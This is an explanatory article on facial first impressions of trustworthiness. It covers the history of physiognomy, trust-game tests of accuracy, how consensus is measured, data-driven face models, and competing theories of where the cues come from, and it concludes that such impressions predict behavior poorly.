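# Facial first impressions of trustworthiness and how poorly they predict behavior

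## What a facial impression is and how its truth can be tested

A facial trustworthiness impression is a judgment of how far to trust a stranger, based only on the stranger's face. People make these judgments within a fraction of a second, and psychologists have studied them on and off for about a century. The impressions are highly consistent when averaged over many judges, but they predict behavior poorly. Sutherland and Young (2022), reviewing the field, conclude that they have "at best only limited accuracy", and Over and Cook, in a newer review, call them "rarely accurate". They still influence hiring, lending, criminal sentencing and elections.

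*Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2015), a review of the research, begins with a guest who arrives at a party knowing nobody. Two people stand near the door, one lively-looking and one glum, and the guest already knows which of them to approach. The review prints both faces. A computer generated them from a model of what leads people to judge a face extroverted, so the guest has a firm preference between two people who don't exist.

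In an essay for Chicago Booth, the psychologist Alexander Todorov remarks that a parent choosing a babysitter from two photographs will hire the candidate who looks more trustworthy. The parent has no references and has never seen either candidate with a child.

In this research, the parent is the perceiver, the person who judges a face, and each candidate is a target, the person whose face the perceiver judges. Three questions about them are easy to confuse. The first is whether other parents would pick the same candidate, which is a question about consensus, or how far perceivers agree about the same faces. The second is whether the chosen candidate is the more reliable one, which is a question about accuracy, or how far impressions match the targets' past or present behavior. The third is whether the parent hires based on the photograph or calls a previous employer first.

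Agreement about a face doesn't show that the impression is accurate. If a hundred people independently find the same face shifty, they may be applying a shared stereotype. In an experiment reported in *Stereotypes* (1926), Stuart Rice showed 141 Dartmouth students nine portraits cut from the Boston Herald. He told them that the men were a bootlegger, a European premier, a Bolshevik, a US senator, a labor leader, an editor-politician, two manufacturers and a financier, and asked them to match each portrait to a description. The Bolshevik was Leonid Krassin, the Soviet envoy in Paris, who wore a wing collar and a Van Dyke beard. Fifty-nine students picked him as the senator and nine as the Bolshevik.

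Rice also measured how much the students agreed about each portrait. They agreed most about three of the nine men, but the most common answer was right for only one of them, the bootlegger, who wore a cap and turned-up collar and had a cigar between his teeth. Over the whole set the students made 337 correct identifications, compared with about 168 expected from guessing, and clothes do give some clue to occupation. But the level of agreement about a portrait did not show whether the students were right about it.

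Rice also tested something closer to trustworthiness than occupation. He asked other students to rank the same portraits for craftiness, which he defined as a readiness to take unfair advantage in a business negotiation. Students who knew who the men were ranked the steel magnate Charles Schwab and Senator Pepper as less crafty than did students who knew nothing about them, although both groups saw the same photographs.

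Consensus among perceivers does not show that their impressions are accurate. Each rating of a face can be treated as the sum of a part that all perceivers share, a part specific to the individual perceiver, and noise. Averaging over many perceivers cancels the last two and leaves the shared part. Consensus is high when the shared part is large compared with the rest. Accuracy is the correlation between the shared part and how the people rated behave, and it could be strongly positive, zero or negative at any level of consensus. Adding perceivers makes the average more stable but does not make the shared part more accurate. Disagreement does limit accuracy, however, because perceivers who contradict one another about a face cannot all be right.

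People might share an impression when rating faces on a seven-point scale, where they risk nothing, and then ignore it when their own money is at stake. Whether they act on the impression therefore needs a separate test. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, measured how much money people would hand over to partners with different faces.

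### From Lavater to the 2000s

Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from outward appearance, treated all of these questions as one for more than two thousand years. The oldest surviving treatise on it, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, argues that soft hair indicates cowardice in people because timid animals such as deer, hares and sheep have soft coats, while brave ones such as lions and wild boars have coarse coats.

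Judging character from faces had a poor reputation, close to that of palm reading, until the Zurich pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater published four volumes on it between 1775 and 1778. In *Face Value*, a 2017 history of the subject, Todorov counts twenty English, sixteen German and fifteen French editions within a few decades. According to an 1801 obituary, households at one time would hardly hire a servant without comparing the candidate's features with Lavater's engravings. His evidence was mostly portraits of people whose character he already knew, so seeing a superior man in a profile of Julius Caesar did not test whether he could read character from a face.

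The Göttingen physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg rejected Lavater's claims at the time. Lavater had thought it absurd that Newton or Leibniz might have resembled a member of one of the peoples he considered inferior, and Lichtenberg replied, "Why not?" Lavater's books still had admirers, including the captain of the Beagle, who nearly refused to take Charles Darwin on the voyage because he thought Darwin's nose showed a lack of energy and determination.

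In the nineteenth century, the search moved to prisons. Cesare Lombroso, the Italian founder of criminal anthropology, held that physical characteristics identify the criminal. In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, Galton (1909) recalled that the inspector of prisons in England had asked him to examine photographs of convicts for the types of feature, "if there be any", that go with different kinds of crime. Galton blended many portraits into one, which should have brought out any facial type the criminals shared, because averaging preserves common features and blurs individual ones. Instead, the villainous look disappeared, and the composites looked better than the men in the original portraits.

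Charles Goring's 1913 report on English convicts included a comparison that Rice later retold. A prison governor had drawn sketches of criminals from life, and a composite of them looked highly abnormal. A composite of the same number of photographs, chosen at random from prison files, looked ordinary, so the abnormality had come from the governor's drawing. Despite this evidence, the Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton, who measured more than 17,000 people in the 1930s, concluded that criminals were physically inferior, as Becky Little recounts in an article for the History channel.

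Employers had meanwhile taken up face reading too. Katherine Blackford and Arthur Newcomb taught them to choose staff by appearance and to treat letters of recommendation as worthless. Psychologists tested such systems and found little support for them. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a hiring manual of the 1920s, warned that scientific investigators had "uniformly failed" to find useful correlations between facial or bodily signs and character. In 1928 the American psychologist Clark Hull wrote that the results "certainly look very bad for the judgment of character on the basis of photographs". By about 1930, psychologists, Hull among them, had established that perceivers agree with one another, and the field had concluded fairly firmly that their judgments were not accurate.

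The subject came back in the 2000s, when experimenters could flash faces on a screen for a tenth of a second and build artificial faces that varied only in the features they wanted to study. This work produced solid findings on consensus, but a run of papers also reported that people can guess political orientation, sexual orientation or criminality from photographs at better than chance. In a 2018 Scientific American essay, *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, Todorov called this revival of physiognomy an unintended consequence of the progress in his own field. Few researchers on either side defend anything like Lavater's system. The two sides argue over whether there is a kernel of truth, meaning that impressions, though mostly wrong, are right slightly more often than chance.

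### The trust game

To test whether a facial impression is accurate, researchers need a record of how the person judged behaved. Many get it from the trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995 as the investment game. One player, the trustor, decides whether to send money to the other, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return.

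This invented round uses the amounts used in Zurich in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022). Mara, the trustor, and Jonas, the trustee, each start with 12 francs. Mara sees only a photograph of Jonas and may send him 10 francs or keep everything. She sends the 10, leaving her with 2. The experimenter triples the money, so Jonas receives 30 francs and holds 42. He may return any amount from 0 to 30. If he returns 15, Mara finishes with 17 francs and Jonas with 27, both more than they started with. If he returns nothing, she finishes with 2 and he with 42.

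Suppose every trustee returns either 15 francs or nothing. Mara gains 5 francs from a trustee who returns 15 and loses 10 to one who returns nothing, so sending the money pays on average only if more than two thirds of trustees return 15. If photographs helped her tell the two apart, she could earn more by sending money only to those who would return 15. The game can therefore test whether impressions from faces are accurate.

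The game also tests the trustee, because honesty costs money. A trustee who cares only about cash keeps the whole 30. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and both players end up with 12. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that being trustworthy never pays in money when the players meet only once. According to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe also kept everyone anonymous, so that no one could return money to protect a reputation. Many trustees return money anyway and many do not, so researchers can check whether impressions predict who does.

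The rules vary between laboratories. *Facial Masculinity*, a study of men's faces and behavior, lets the trustor send 30 of 50 points, which the experimenter quadruples to 120, and the trustee either keeps all of it or returns half. That rule sorts trustees into two classes, whereas the Zurich rule gives each trustee a score. Jaeger and colleagues had trustees state in advance what they would return if they received the money, repeated this over five rounds with different partners and no feedback, and used the average as the measure of trustworthiness. They photographed everyone from the same distance, against the same background and with a neutral expression, so that nobody could submit a flattering portrait. Other participants then played as trustors and had only those photographs to judge by. One randomly drawn round paid real money, so misplaced trust could cost them.

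*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, distinguishes two common ways to score the results. One is a correlation across faces, which shows whether targets with higher average ratings also behave better. The other is a hit rate, which shows whether perceivers do better than chance when they have to call each target trustworthy or untrustworthy. If half of the targets are trustworthy, chance is 50 percent.

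### What counts as "actual" trustworthiness

Researchers use several proxies for trustworthiness, including money returned in a laboratory. *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) lists earlier studies that used criminal convictions, clinicians' assessments of honesty, or willingness to take part in experiments that involved deception. The paper's own studies used arrests, corporate fraud, war crimes against prisoners, and cheating on a test to win a cash prize.

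Each of these measures captures only part of a person's conduct. A trustee who returns 15 francs may be repaying trust or may simply like to split money evenly, and in either case has made only one small payment to a stranger. A student who cheats on a laboratory test may be scrupulous with friends, and one who does not cheat may only fear getting caught. Being willing to lie when an experimenter asks is different from being willing to lie to a business partner. A criminal record depends on the police and the courts as well as on the person's conduct. Criminal records omit offenders who were never caught, so a comparison group of "honest" executives may contain a few undetected frauds, and they include people whose offense had little to do with breaking trust.

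A weak correlation between impressions and behavior in a single trust game is compatible with a stronger link between impressions and general trustworthiness. Suppose impressions correlated 0.4 with a person's general trustworthiness, and general trustworthiness correlated 0.5 with what that person does in the game. If nothing else links the face to the game, impressions would correlate 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, with behavior in it. This reasoning assumes that people have a general level of trustworthiness, but Rule and colleagues say it is unclear whether trustworthiness is a stable characteristic or varies with the situation. They therefore studied very different kinds of misconduct. If trustworthiness is visible in the face, perceivers should be able to pick out the offenders in at least one of them.

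## How quickly people judge a face and how far they agree

Good evidence supports the popular claim that people form impressions of a face within a tenth of a second. The other popular claim, that people largely agree about these impressions, is true of ratings averaged over large panels, but two individuals agree much less than those averages suggest.

### A tenth of a second

In *First impressions* (2006), Willis and Todorov ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. They showed people unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and compared their judgments with those that people made without a time limit. Judgments after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and a longer look did not significantly raise the correlation for any of the five traits.

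When people saw a face for 500 milliseconds instead of 100, they judged it more negatively, answered faster and felt more confident. Increasing the time to 1,000 milliseconds barely changed their judgments, though their confidence kept rising on some traits. Willis and Todorov concluded that extra time may simply boost confidence, and a confident impression can still be wrong. People who looked longer were also less likely to rate a face as uniformly good or bad across traits.

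After seeing a face for a tenth of a second, people rate its trustworthiness roughly as others do with more time. When researchers write that people judge trustworthiness "above chance" after a brief glimpse, they mean that these quick ratings correlate with other people's unhurried ratings of the same faces.

Another weakness of the 2006 experiments is that a face shown for 100 milliseconds may have remained visible for longer, because its image lingers on the retina after the screen goes blank. Later experimenters immediately covered each face with a mask, a patterned image that interrupts the processing of whatever came before it. In 2009 Todorov and two co-authors did this with exposures from 17 milliseconds to unlimited time. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* (Qi and He, 2025) summarizes the results, reporting that trustworthiness judgments rose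 above chance at 33 milliseconds. (The exposures increase in steps of about 17 milliseconds because that is how often a common computer screen redraws its picture.) Todorov and colleagues, reviewing this and similar work, put the minimum at 34 milliseconds and found no further change in impressions beyond 200.

South Palomares and Young (2017), in *Facial First Impressions of Partner Preference Traits*, ran a stricter version with ordinary photographs from the internet, which varied in pose, age and expression. Thirty students rated faces of the opposite sex, seeing each face only once, for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. A scrambled version of the same photograph, with the same colors and brightness, then masked the face until the student answered. The researchers correlated each student's ratings with the average ratings of a separate panel that had viewed the same photographs with no time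 limit. Even at 33 milliseconds, the students' trustworthiness ratings correlated with the panel's far more strongly than chance would explain. The correlation was slightly higher at 100 milliseconds and did not rise further at 500.

A further experiment used artificial faces, each blended from six photographs of young adults who had all scored high or all scored low on the trait in question. Participants judged trustworthiness as well at 33 milliseconds as they did with a longer exposure, but the task was easier because half the faces were designed to look trustworthy and half to look untrustworthy. The same participants also sorted some photographs by sex, and they got 86 percent right at 33 milliseconds and 95 percent at 100. If people who fail to see a face guess its sex and are right half the time, 86 percent correct means they missed roughly a quarter of the faces. So the small loss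 at 33 milliseconds may come from faces that people didn't properly see, rather than from slower judgment of the faces they did see.

People cannot move their eyes to a new spot in 33 milliseconds, so at that speed they must judge a face from a single glance. Some evidence suggests they take in less than the correlations imply. Qi and He describe an experiment with composite faces that paired a trustworthy-looking upper half with an untrustworthy-looking lower half, or the reverse. Participants rated both types alike when they saw them for less than 100 milliseconds, but preferred those with the trustworthy upper half when they had more time. A very short look may be enough when all parts of a face give the same impression, but weighing one part against another seems to take about 100 milliseconds.

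The faces in these studies were all still pictures. Qi and He analyzed recordings of brain activity from a game in which one player watched live video of another player's face for three seconds, then decided whether to believe a number the other had passed on. Recordings from trials that ended in trust began to differ from those that ended in distrust at about 800 milliseconds and kept differing until the video stopped. This fits the idea that people keep revising an impression while a face keeps moving. It could also mean that the watchers, who knew the other player might be lying, were still deciding whether to believe the number.

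### How far two people agree

Researchers measure consensus in two ways, which can give very different results for the same data. One is the average correlation between two perceivers, usually written r, which researchers calculate by correlating the ratings of every possible pair of perceivers across the same set of faces and averaging the results. An r of 1 would mean that everyone ranks the faces in the same order with the same relative spacing, and an r of 0 that one person's ratings don't help predict another's.

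The other is Cronbach's alpha, which describes the whole panel. It estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of a second panel of the same size. For a panel of n perceivers, with ratings on a common scale,

alpha = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

The formula follows from splitting each rating into a part that all raters share and a part due to personal taste and noise. If one person's ratings have a variance of 1, the shared part accounts for r of it and the rest for 1 − r. Averaging over n people leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the rest by n, so the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n. Alpha is the shared fraction of that variance, r divided by r + (1 − r)/n, and multiplying top and bottom by n gives the formula above.

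In one study by Rule and colleagues, 50 undergraduates rated the trustworthiness of 46 students at another university from photographs with neutral expressions. The average correlation between two raters was .20. With 50 raters, the formula for alpha gives (50 × .20) / (1 + 49 × .20) = 10 / 10.8, or about .93, and the paper reports .92. Most researchers would call that excellent agreement.

Suppose two parents each look at photographs of the same two babysitters and pick the one who seems more trustworthy. If ratings follow a bell curve, an r of .20 between two people's ratings means that the parents will pick the same babysitter about 56 times in 100, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. Two panels of 50 parents, each choosing the babysitter with the higher average rating, would agree about 88 times in 100.

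Alpha rises with the size of the panel even if the individual perceivers agree no better than before:

| Perceivers in the panel | Alpha when r = .10 | Alpha when r = .20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .18 | .33 |
| 5 | .36 | .56 |
| 10 | .53 | .71 |
| 20 | .69 | .83 |
| 50 | .85 | .93 |
| 100 | .92 | .96 |

The column for .10 matches a real case. When Rule and colleagues had another 50 undergraduates rate business executives, pairs of raters correlated at only .10 on average, but alpha was still .86. The formula can also be used to estimate r from alpha. South Palomares and Young had 20 unhurried raters judge the trustworthiness of the internet photographs they used, and they report an alpha of .87, which implies an r of about .25.

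Alpha indicates whether another panel would have produced the same averages, which matters to anyone testing accuracy with averaged ratings. At an alpha of .92, instability in the ratings would shrink a real correlation with behavior by only about 4 percent, so it can't explain why researchers find no link. But quoting a high alpha as proof that people see the same thing in a face is a mistake. For one employer looking at one applicant, r is the relevant number. The average describes how a person with a given face will fare over many encounters with different strangers.

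### The perceiver's share

People can rate the same face differently for several reasons. In *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how much each contributes. They pooled 39 studies from Hehman's research, with 698,829 ratings of some 3,350 faces by about 6,600 people. The faces included those of politicians, baseball players, chief executives, fraternity members and people in police mugshots, and over a fifth of the ratings were of computer-generated heads. Each participant rated faces on a single trait.

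Their model divides the variance in the ratings, a measure of how much they differ, into three parts. The part due to the target is large if nearly everybody gives certain faces high ratings. The part due to the perceiver is large if some people rate every face high and others rate every face low. The model leaves the rest unexplained.

The face being rated accounted for 23.4 percent of the variance in trustworthiness ratings, and the rater for 19.5 percent. These figures cover eight related traits (aggressive, caring, creative, friendly, likable, trustworthy, warm and wise) that earlier work had found to vary together, so they are only approximate for "trustworthy" itself. They fit the correlations between pairs of raters fairly well. Someone who rates every face a point higher than you do can still correlate perfectly with you, so the rater's 19.5 percent drops out of the comparison. Dividing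 23.4 by the remaining 80.5 gives an expected r of about .29. Rule and colleagues report correlations from .10 to .24 for their sets of faces. A more uniform set, such as 30 executives in business dress, should give a lower r because the faces differ less.

The remaining 57 percent of the variance is a mix of noise and personal taste, which can't be separated when people rate each face only once. Hehman and colleagues therefore recruited another 211 people online to rate 50 White faces with neutral expressions, each face twice. A perceiver who rates a face unusually high both times, after allowing for how generous that perceiver is and how well the face does with everyone, is showing personal taste, perhaps because the face reminds them of a favorite teacher. Taste accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance in trustworthiness, which here combined ratings of friendliness and trustworthiness.

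So the personal part of a trustworthiness impression seems at least as large as the part people share. This comparison is rough, because the 32.1 and 23.4 figures come from different sets of faces, and neutral faces probably give people less to agree about. In another of their analyses, of computer-generated faces, the perceiver's own tendency to rate high or low accounted for 26.2 percent of the variance for neutral faces and 17.1 percent for clearly happy or angry ones. This is a first hint that much of the agreement comes from emotional expression.

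People agree about trustworthiness to a middling degree compared with other traits they read from faces. Across all the traits in the pooled data, the share of variation in ratings that came from the face being judged ranged from 6.2 to 70.6 percent. People agreed a great deal about whether a face was typical of its race or sex, and hardly at all about whether it looked creative. Of the judgments about character, friendliness produced the most agreement. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* similarly reports that shared impressions outweigh personal ones for the visible traits of age and gender.

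People also have some sense of which traits they agree on. Hehman and colleagues asked 132 other people how easy it would be to tell each trait from a face, and the traits they called easy tended to have a large target share (correlation of .62).

### Agreement across countries

Most of these raters were American or British. If people elsewhere judge faces quite differently, the agreement among these raters would reflect local custom. Todorov and colleagues cite work in which three- and four-year-olds agreed about faces about as much as adults did, but children pick up local customs early, so this does little to settle whether the agreement is local.

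The valence–dominance model, which Oosterhof and Todorov proposed in 2008, reduces the many judgments people make about a face to two dimensions. One is valence, roughly whether the person seems well-meaning, and trustworthiness ratings follow it closely. The other is dominance. Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *To which world regions does the valence–dominance model of social perception apply?*, repeating the original procedure with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, which they grouped into 11 world regions. The original analysis, which forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, produced the same two dimensions across the regions. The model generalized much less well when the team used a method that lets the dimensions correlate.

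Those results concern how traits cluster. Two countries could cluster traits in the same way and still disagree about which faces look trustworthy, or cluster them differently and agree. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* addresses agreement more directly, using about 2.6 million ratings that 11,481 adults in 45 countries gave to 120 faces. Averaged over 13 traits, differences between individual perceivers accounted for about 29 percent of the variance, and their particular reactions to particular faces for another 16 percent. Country and region together accounted for 3.2 percent. A second, much smaller data set with new faces showed the same pattern. On these figures, knowing where perceivers live helps very little in predicting how they will rate a face, compared with knowing who they are.

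Country is only a rough measure of culture, though, and an average over 13 traits can hide a larger difference on one of them. *Personality Across World Regions Predicts Variability in the Structure of Face Impressions* also argues for local learning. Its first study, with 287,178 participants in 42 regions, found that the way traits go together in a region's residents helps to explain how impressions of those traits go together there. If outgoing people in a region also tended to be reliable, people there would presumably come to see outgoing-looking faces as reliable.

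This does not necessarily conflict with the 3.2 percent. Regional differences can be tiny compared with the differences between individuals and still show up clearly in averages of thousands of people, for the same reason that a panel's average rating can be stable when its members barely agree.

### The face seen just before

Even one person's judgment of a single face can change. In *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*, Marini, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate a computer-generated face for trustworthiness from 1 to 7, then to rate a second face shown for one second. Twenty-five participants saw the first face for one second, and another 25 saw it for nine.

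After people looked at a face for one second, their trustworthiness ratings of the next face shifted slightly towards the level of the first, by 0.04 at the peak. After nine seconds, the ratings shifted away from it by 0.08, so a trustworthy face made the next one seem a little less trustworthy. The researchers suggest that the visual system keeps vision steady by smoothing over small changes between brief, similar images, and recalibrates after long exposure to one kind of image. An earlier study found no shift towards the previous face in trustworthiness ratings, possibly because its faces varied too little in trustworthiness.

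The faces came from three artificial identities, which the researchers had altered to look more or less trustworthy. When both faces in a pair had the same identity, the one-second look moved the second rating towards the first by 0.22. When the identities differed, the second rating moved away from the first, by 0.08 after one second and by 0.13 after nine. Strangers we meet in a row are different people, so contrast should be the usual effect in everyday life. These shifts are very small on a seven-point scale, and they come from 50 people and three artificial identities.

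Photographs of real people produced a bigger contrast effect. Rule and colleagues asked students to rate the trustworthiness of 38 unidentified Nobel Peace Prize winners, whose pictures were mixed with those of minor celebrities who had been arrested. The laureates averaged 4.23 out of 7 when the celebrities appeared in police mugshots. With a different group of students, the same pictures of the laureates averaged 3.96 when the celebrities appeared in publicity photographs. A rating of 4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other faces were in the set. If the effect carries over to job interviews, an applicant may look slightly more honest when interviewed after someone who looks dishonest.

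## What makes a face look trustworthy

If a panel's average ratings of a set of faces are stable, something in the faces must drive the part of the impression that perceivers share. Changing one feature at a time is an impractical way to find it. Twenty features with two versions each make more than a million faces, and researchers can't know in advance whether the relevant feature is the mouth, the lips or the corner of the lips. Todorov and colleagues add that some relevant features may not have names. Many researchers therefore generate faces at random, collect ratings, and use statistics to find out what the ratings depend on.

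### Building a model of a trustworthy face

Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, started with FaceGen, a commercial program that makes artificial heads from a database of laser scans of real people. The program stores a head as a mesh of points. Principal components analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few independent ones, finds how those points tend to vary together across people. Oosterhof and Todorov kept the 50 components that describe symmetric face shape and left out skin texture. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at its center. Each dimension moves every point on the mesh a little, so none stands for a single feature such as the nose or the jaw.

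The program then picked 300 points at random, which produced 300 faces that belong to nobody. All of them had European features and a neutral expression. Twenty-nine students rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The next step was to find the direction in the space along which ratings rise fastest. The simplest way is to calculate, for each dimension k,

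d(k) = the sum over all faces of (the face's rating − the average rating) × (the face's position on dimension k).

If people tend to give high ratings to faces that lie far along a dimension, d(k) comes out large and positive. If the dimension has nothing to do with trustworthiness, the terms roughly cancel. Taken together, the 50 values of d point in the direction of greater trustworthiness. (The shortcut works because random faces vary independently on each dimension. With real photographs, a researcher would need a regression to separate the overlapping effects.)

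In an invented example with only two dimensions, four faces lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their average ratings are 6.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 3.5. The overall average is 5, so the faces differ from it by 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for the first dimension and 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4 for the second. Moving any face two steps along the second dimension for every step along the first should therefore make it look more trustworthy.

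Oosterhof and Todorov tested a linear model of this kind on faces not used to build it. They made seven versions of each of 20 faces, ranging from 4.5 standard deviations below average on the trustworthiness direction to 4.5 above, and a new group of students rated them. The ratings followed the model but changed more at the untrustworthy end. At the trustworthy end, the two most extreme versions were rated slightly less trustworthy than the one before them. People seem to distinguish better among untrustworthy-looking faces than among trustworthy-looking ones.

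The model describes the ratings of the panel as a whole, not those of any one student. The original ratings had an alpha of .81, which for 29 raters implies that two students' ratings correlated at only about .13 on average.

### Two dimensions, then three

Trustworthiness is one of many traits that people read from faces. To find out which ones come to mind unprompted, Oosterhof and Todorov gave 55 students photographs of amateur actors and asked them to write down everything they thought about each person. The students produced more than 1,100 statements, and 14 traits covered about two thirds of them. Another 327 people rated the same 66 photographs on these traits and on dominance. Raters hardly agreed on two of the traits, so the researchers dropped those and ran a principal components analysis on the average ratings for the other 13.

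The first component accounted for 63.3 percent of the variance. Positive trait ratings all rose with it and negative ones all fell, so the researchers called it valence. The second accounted for 18.3 percent and was related mainly to dominance, aggressiveness and confidence. No other component reached 6 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, trustworthiness still correlated .92 with the first component, and dominance .87 with the second.

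Trustworthiness ratings correlate at .92 with general goodness, so people who call a face trustworthy may mostly mean that they like the look of it. Most experimenters don't define the word for participants. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (Sutherland and Young, 2022) describes a study that did, and its results also suggest this. When participants were told that a trustworthy person is someone who can be relied on as honest and truthful, their ratings no longer correlated closely with the main dimension, which in that study was warmth.

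Trustworthiness and dominance can be combined to reproduce other judgments. A threatening person should seem both ill-intentioned and able to do harm, so Oosterhof and Todorov combined untrustworthiness and dominance in equal parts to get a direction for threat. It was nearly identical to the direction they got when people rated the 300 faces for threat. But the two dimensions are independent partly because of the method. In the artificial faces, the dominance direction leaned towards untrustworthiness, and the researchers rotated it by 28 degrees to make the two perpendicular.

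In 2013 a team led by the psychologist Clare Sutherland applied the same approach to a large and varied sample of photographs from the internet. According to Todorov and colleagues, the team found the same two dimensions and a third, which it called youthful attractiveness. A data-driven model can only detect a cue that varies in the faces people rate. The 2008 study could hardly have found the third dimension because its actors were all between 20 and 30 and its computer-generated faces varied little in age. Sutherland's photographs also included people wearing glasses, and traces of glasses appeared when the team blended the most intelligent-looking faces into one.

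Sutherland and Young report that later studies have found two to four dimensions in impressions of faces, which together account for some 70 to 80 percent of the variance. The first always concerns whether the person seems to mean well, and the fourth, when it appears, concerns masculinity and femininity.

### The cues

Researchers can exaggerate the features a model relies on to make them easier to see. Oosterhof and Todorov altered faces by up to 8 standard deviations in either direction along their model's trustworthiness dimension, then asked 19 shoppers in a mall what emotion each face showed. The shoppers called the most untrustworthy faces angry, the most trustworthy ones happy and those in the middle neutral. The model was built without any information about emotion, from faces that were all meant to be neutral. The students who rated those faces must have been responding to slight,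 accidental resemblances to a smile or a scowl. Along the dominance dimension, faces changed from feminine and baby-faced to masculine and mature.

Resemblance to a smile or to anger is the best-supported cue. The evidence for femininity is more mixed. The 2008 model made faces more feminine as it made them more trustworthy, though the effect was stronger for dominance, and Todorov and colleagues list femininity among the marks of a trustworthy-looking face. But Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, measured how masculine or feminine each face's shape was and found no significant correlation with trustworthiness ratings. These results may differ because femininity affects impressions of trustworthiness through features other than shape, such as skin or a softer expression.

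Attractive faces look trustworthy. Oosterhof and Todorov found a strong correlation of .79 between ratings of the two traits. In *Similarities and Differences in Chinese and Caucasian Adults' Use of Facial Cues*, attractiveness alone accounted for 79 percent of the variance in Caucasian participants' average trustworthiness ratings of 300 faces, and 93 percent in Chinese participants'. Adding many facial measurements explained a further 18 and 5 percent, respectively. The two impressions are still separable. Todorov and colleagues show that subtracting the attractiveness direction from the trustworthiness direction produces faces that look more trustworthy but less attractive.

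Older faces in the internet photographs looked less attractive but, if they were feminine, more trustworthy. Adults with baby-like features, such as large eyes and a round face, strike people as honest, kind and naive, so looking either older or more childlike can make a face seem more trustworthy.

Faces also look more trustworthy the closer they are to the average face, a quality called typicality. Todorov and colleagues varied faces along nine random directions in face space, none related to any trait they had modeled. Raters trusted faces less the further they lay from the average, whatever the direction. Leger and colleagues also found that distinctive face shapes received lower trustworthiness ratings. What counts as average depends on the faces a person is used to, and looking at distorted faces for a few minutes is enough to shift it.

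None of these cues alone can explain why a face looks trustworthy. Sutherland and Young point out that a smile may look confident or appeasing depending on the tilt of the head and the sex of the person. They also describe a study in which researchers marked up 65 physical features on everyday photographs and trained a neural network to predict people's impressions from those features. The network predicted more than half of the variance in impressions of new photographs.

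Another method, reverse correlation, needs no scanned heads. The experimenter makes hundreds of slightly different versions of one face photograph by covering it with random visual noise, which might darken the brows in one version and make a corner of the mouth look lifted in another. Participants say which versions look trustworthy, and the experimenter averages the noise from those versions. Specks that made no difference cancel out, while those that influenced the judgments remain. Adding the average to the original photograph gives a picture of what the participants were looking for. Todorov and colleagues report that these pictures resemble the faces generated by the 2008 model, and that the mouth, eyes, eyebrows and hair matter most. The original photograph can still bias the result, but the method relies on different assumptions from the 50-dimensional model, so the agreement between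 their results is reassuring.

### Three explanations for the shared cues

The psychologist Paul Secord proposed in the 1950s that people mistake passing states for lasting traits. A smiling person is probably friendly at that moment, but people who see the smile conclude that the person is friendly in general. Secord also thought that people attribute a friend's or relative's qualities to strangers who resemble that person. Leslie Zebrowitz and her colleagues developed these ideas into the theory of overgeneralization, which holds that people read traits into a face because it resembles an expression, a baby or a familiar type. The theory explains how an impression can be fast, widely shared and wrong. Noticing anger is useful, for example, but people wrongly respond the same way to someone whose eyebrows are naturally low.

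Over and Cook (2018), in *Where do spontaneous first impressions of faces come from?*, argue that most links between faces and traits are learned. In their theory, called Trait Inference Mapping, experience connects a person's mental map of faces to their mental map of characters. Someone who once had a kind teacher with a long face may expect other people with long faces to be kind. But personal experience can't explain errors that a whole community shares, because its members have not all met the same misleading people. Over and Cook attribute these shared errors to culture, since storybooks, films and propaganda show everyone the same villains with the same kinds of face. Cook, Eggleston and Over (2022), in *The cultural learning account of first impressions*, add rituals such as Halloween, when American children learn what a witch looks like.

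The third explanation is that natural selection gave people a way to detect trustworthiness, because those who could tell friends from enemies were more likely to survive. Over and Cook object that its supporters have never specified exactly what people inherit. Cook and colleagues also ask why genes would come to encode knowledge that produces wrong judgments. Siddique, Sutherland and colleagues suggest in *Development of face-based trustworthiness impressions in childhood* that a quick judgment can be worth having even if it is often wrong, as long as it contains a kernel of truth.

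These explanations are partly compatible. Overgeneralization relies on an ability to read expressions, which may have evolved. Over and Cook accept that inborn reactions, such as tenderness towards babies, can make some links between faces and character traits easier to learn than others. The disagreement is over whether people also inherit some of these links.

### Evidence from children and other cultures

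Impressions can be learned even if they are quick and hard to suppress, though some researchers have argued that these qualities mean they must be innate. Reading is learned, yet practiced readers can't help reading a word put in front of them. People also tend to judge those who wear glasses as intelligent within a tenth of a second, and find it hard to stop. Cook and colleagues point out that glasses have existed for less than 800 years, so nobody can have inherited this impression.

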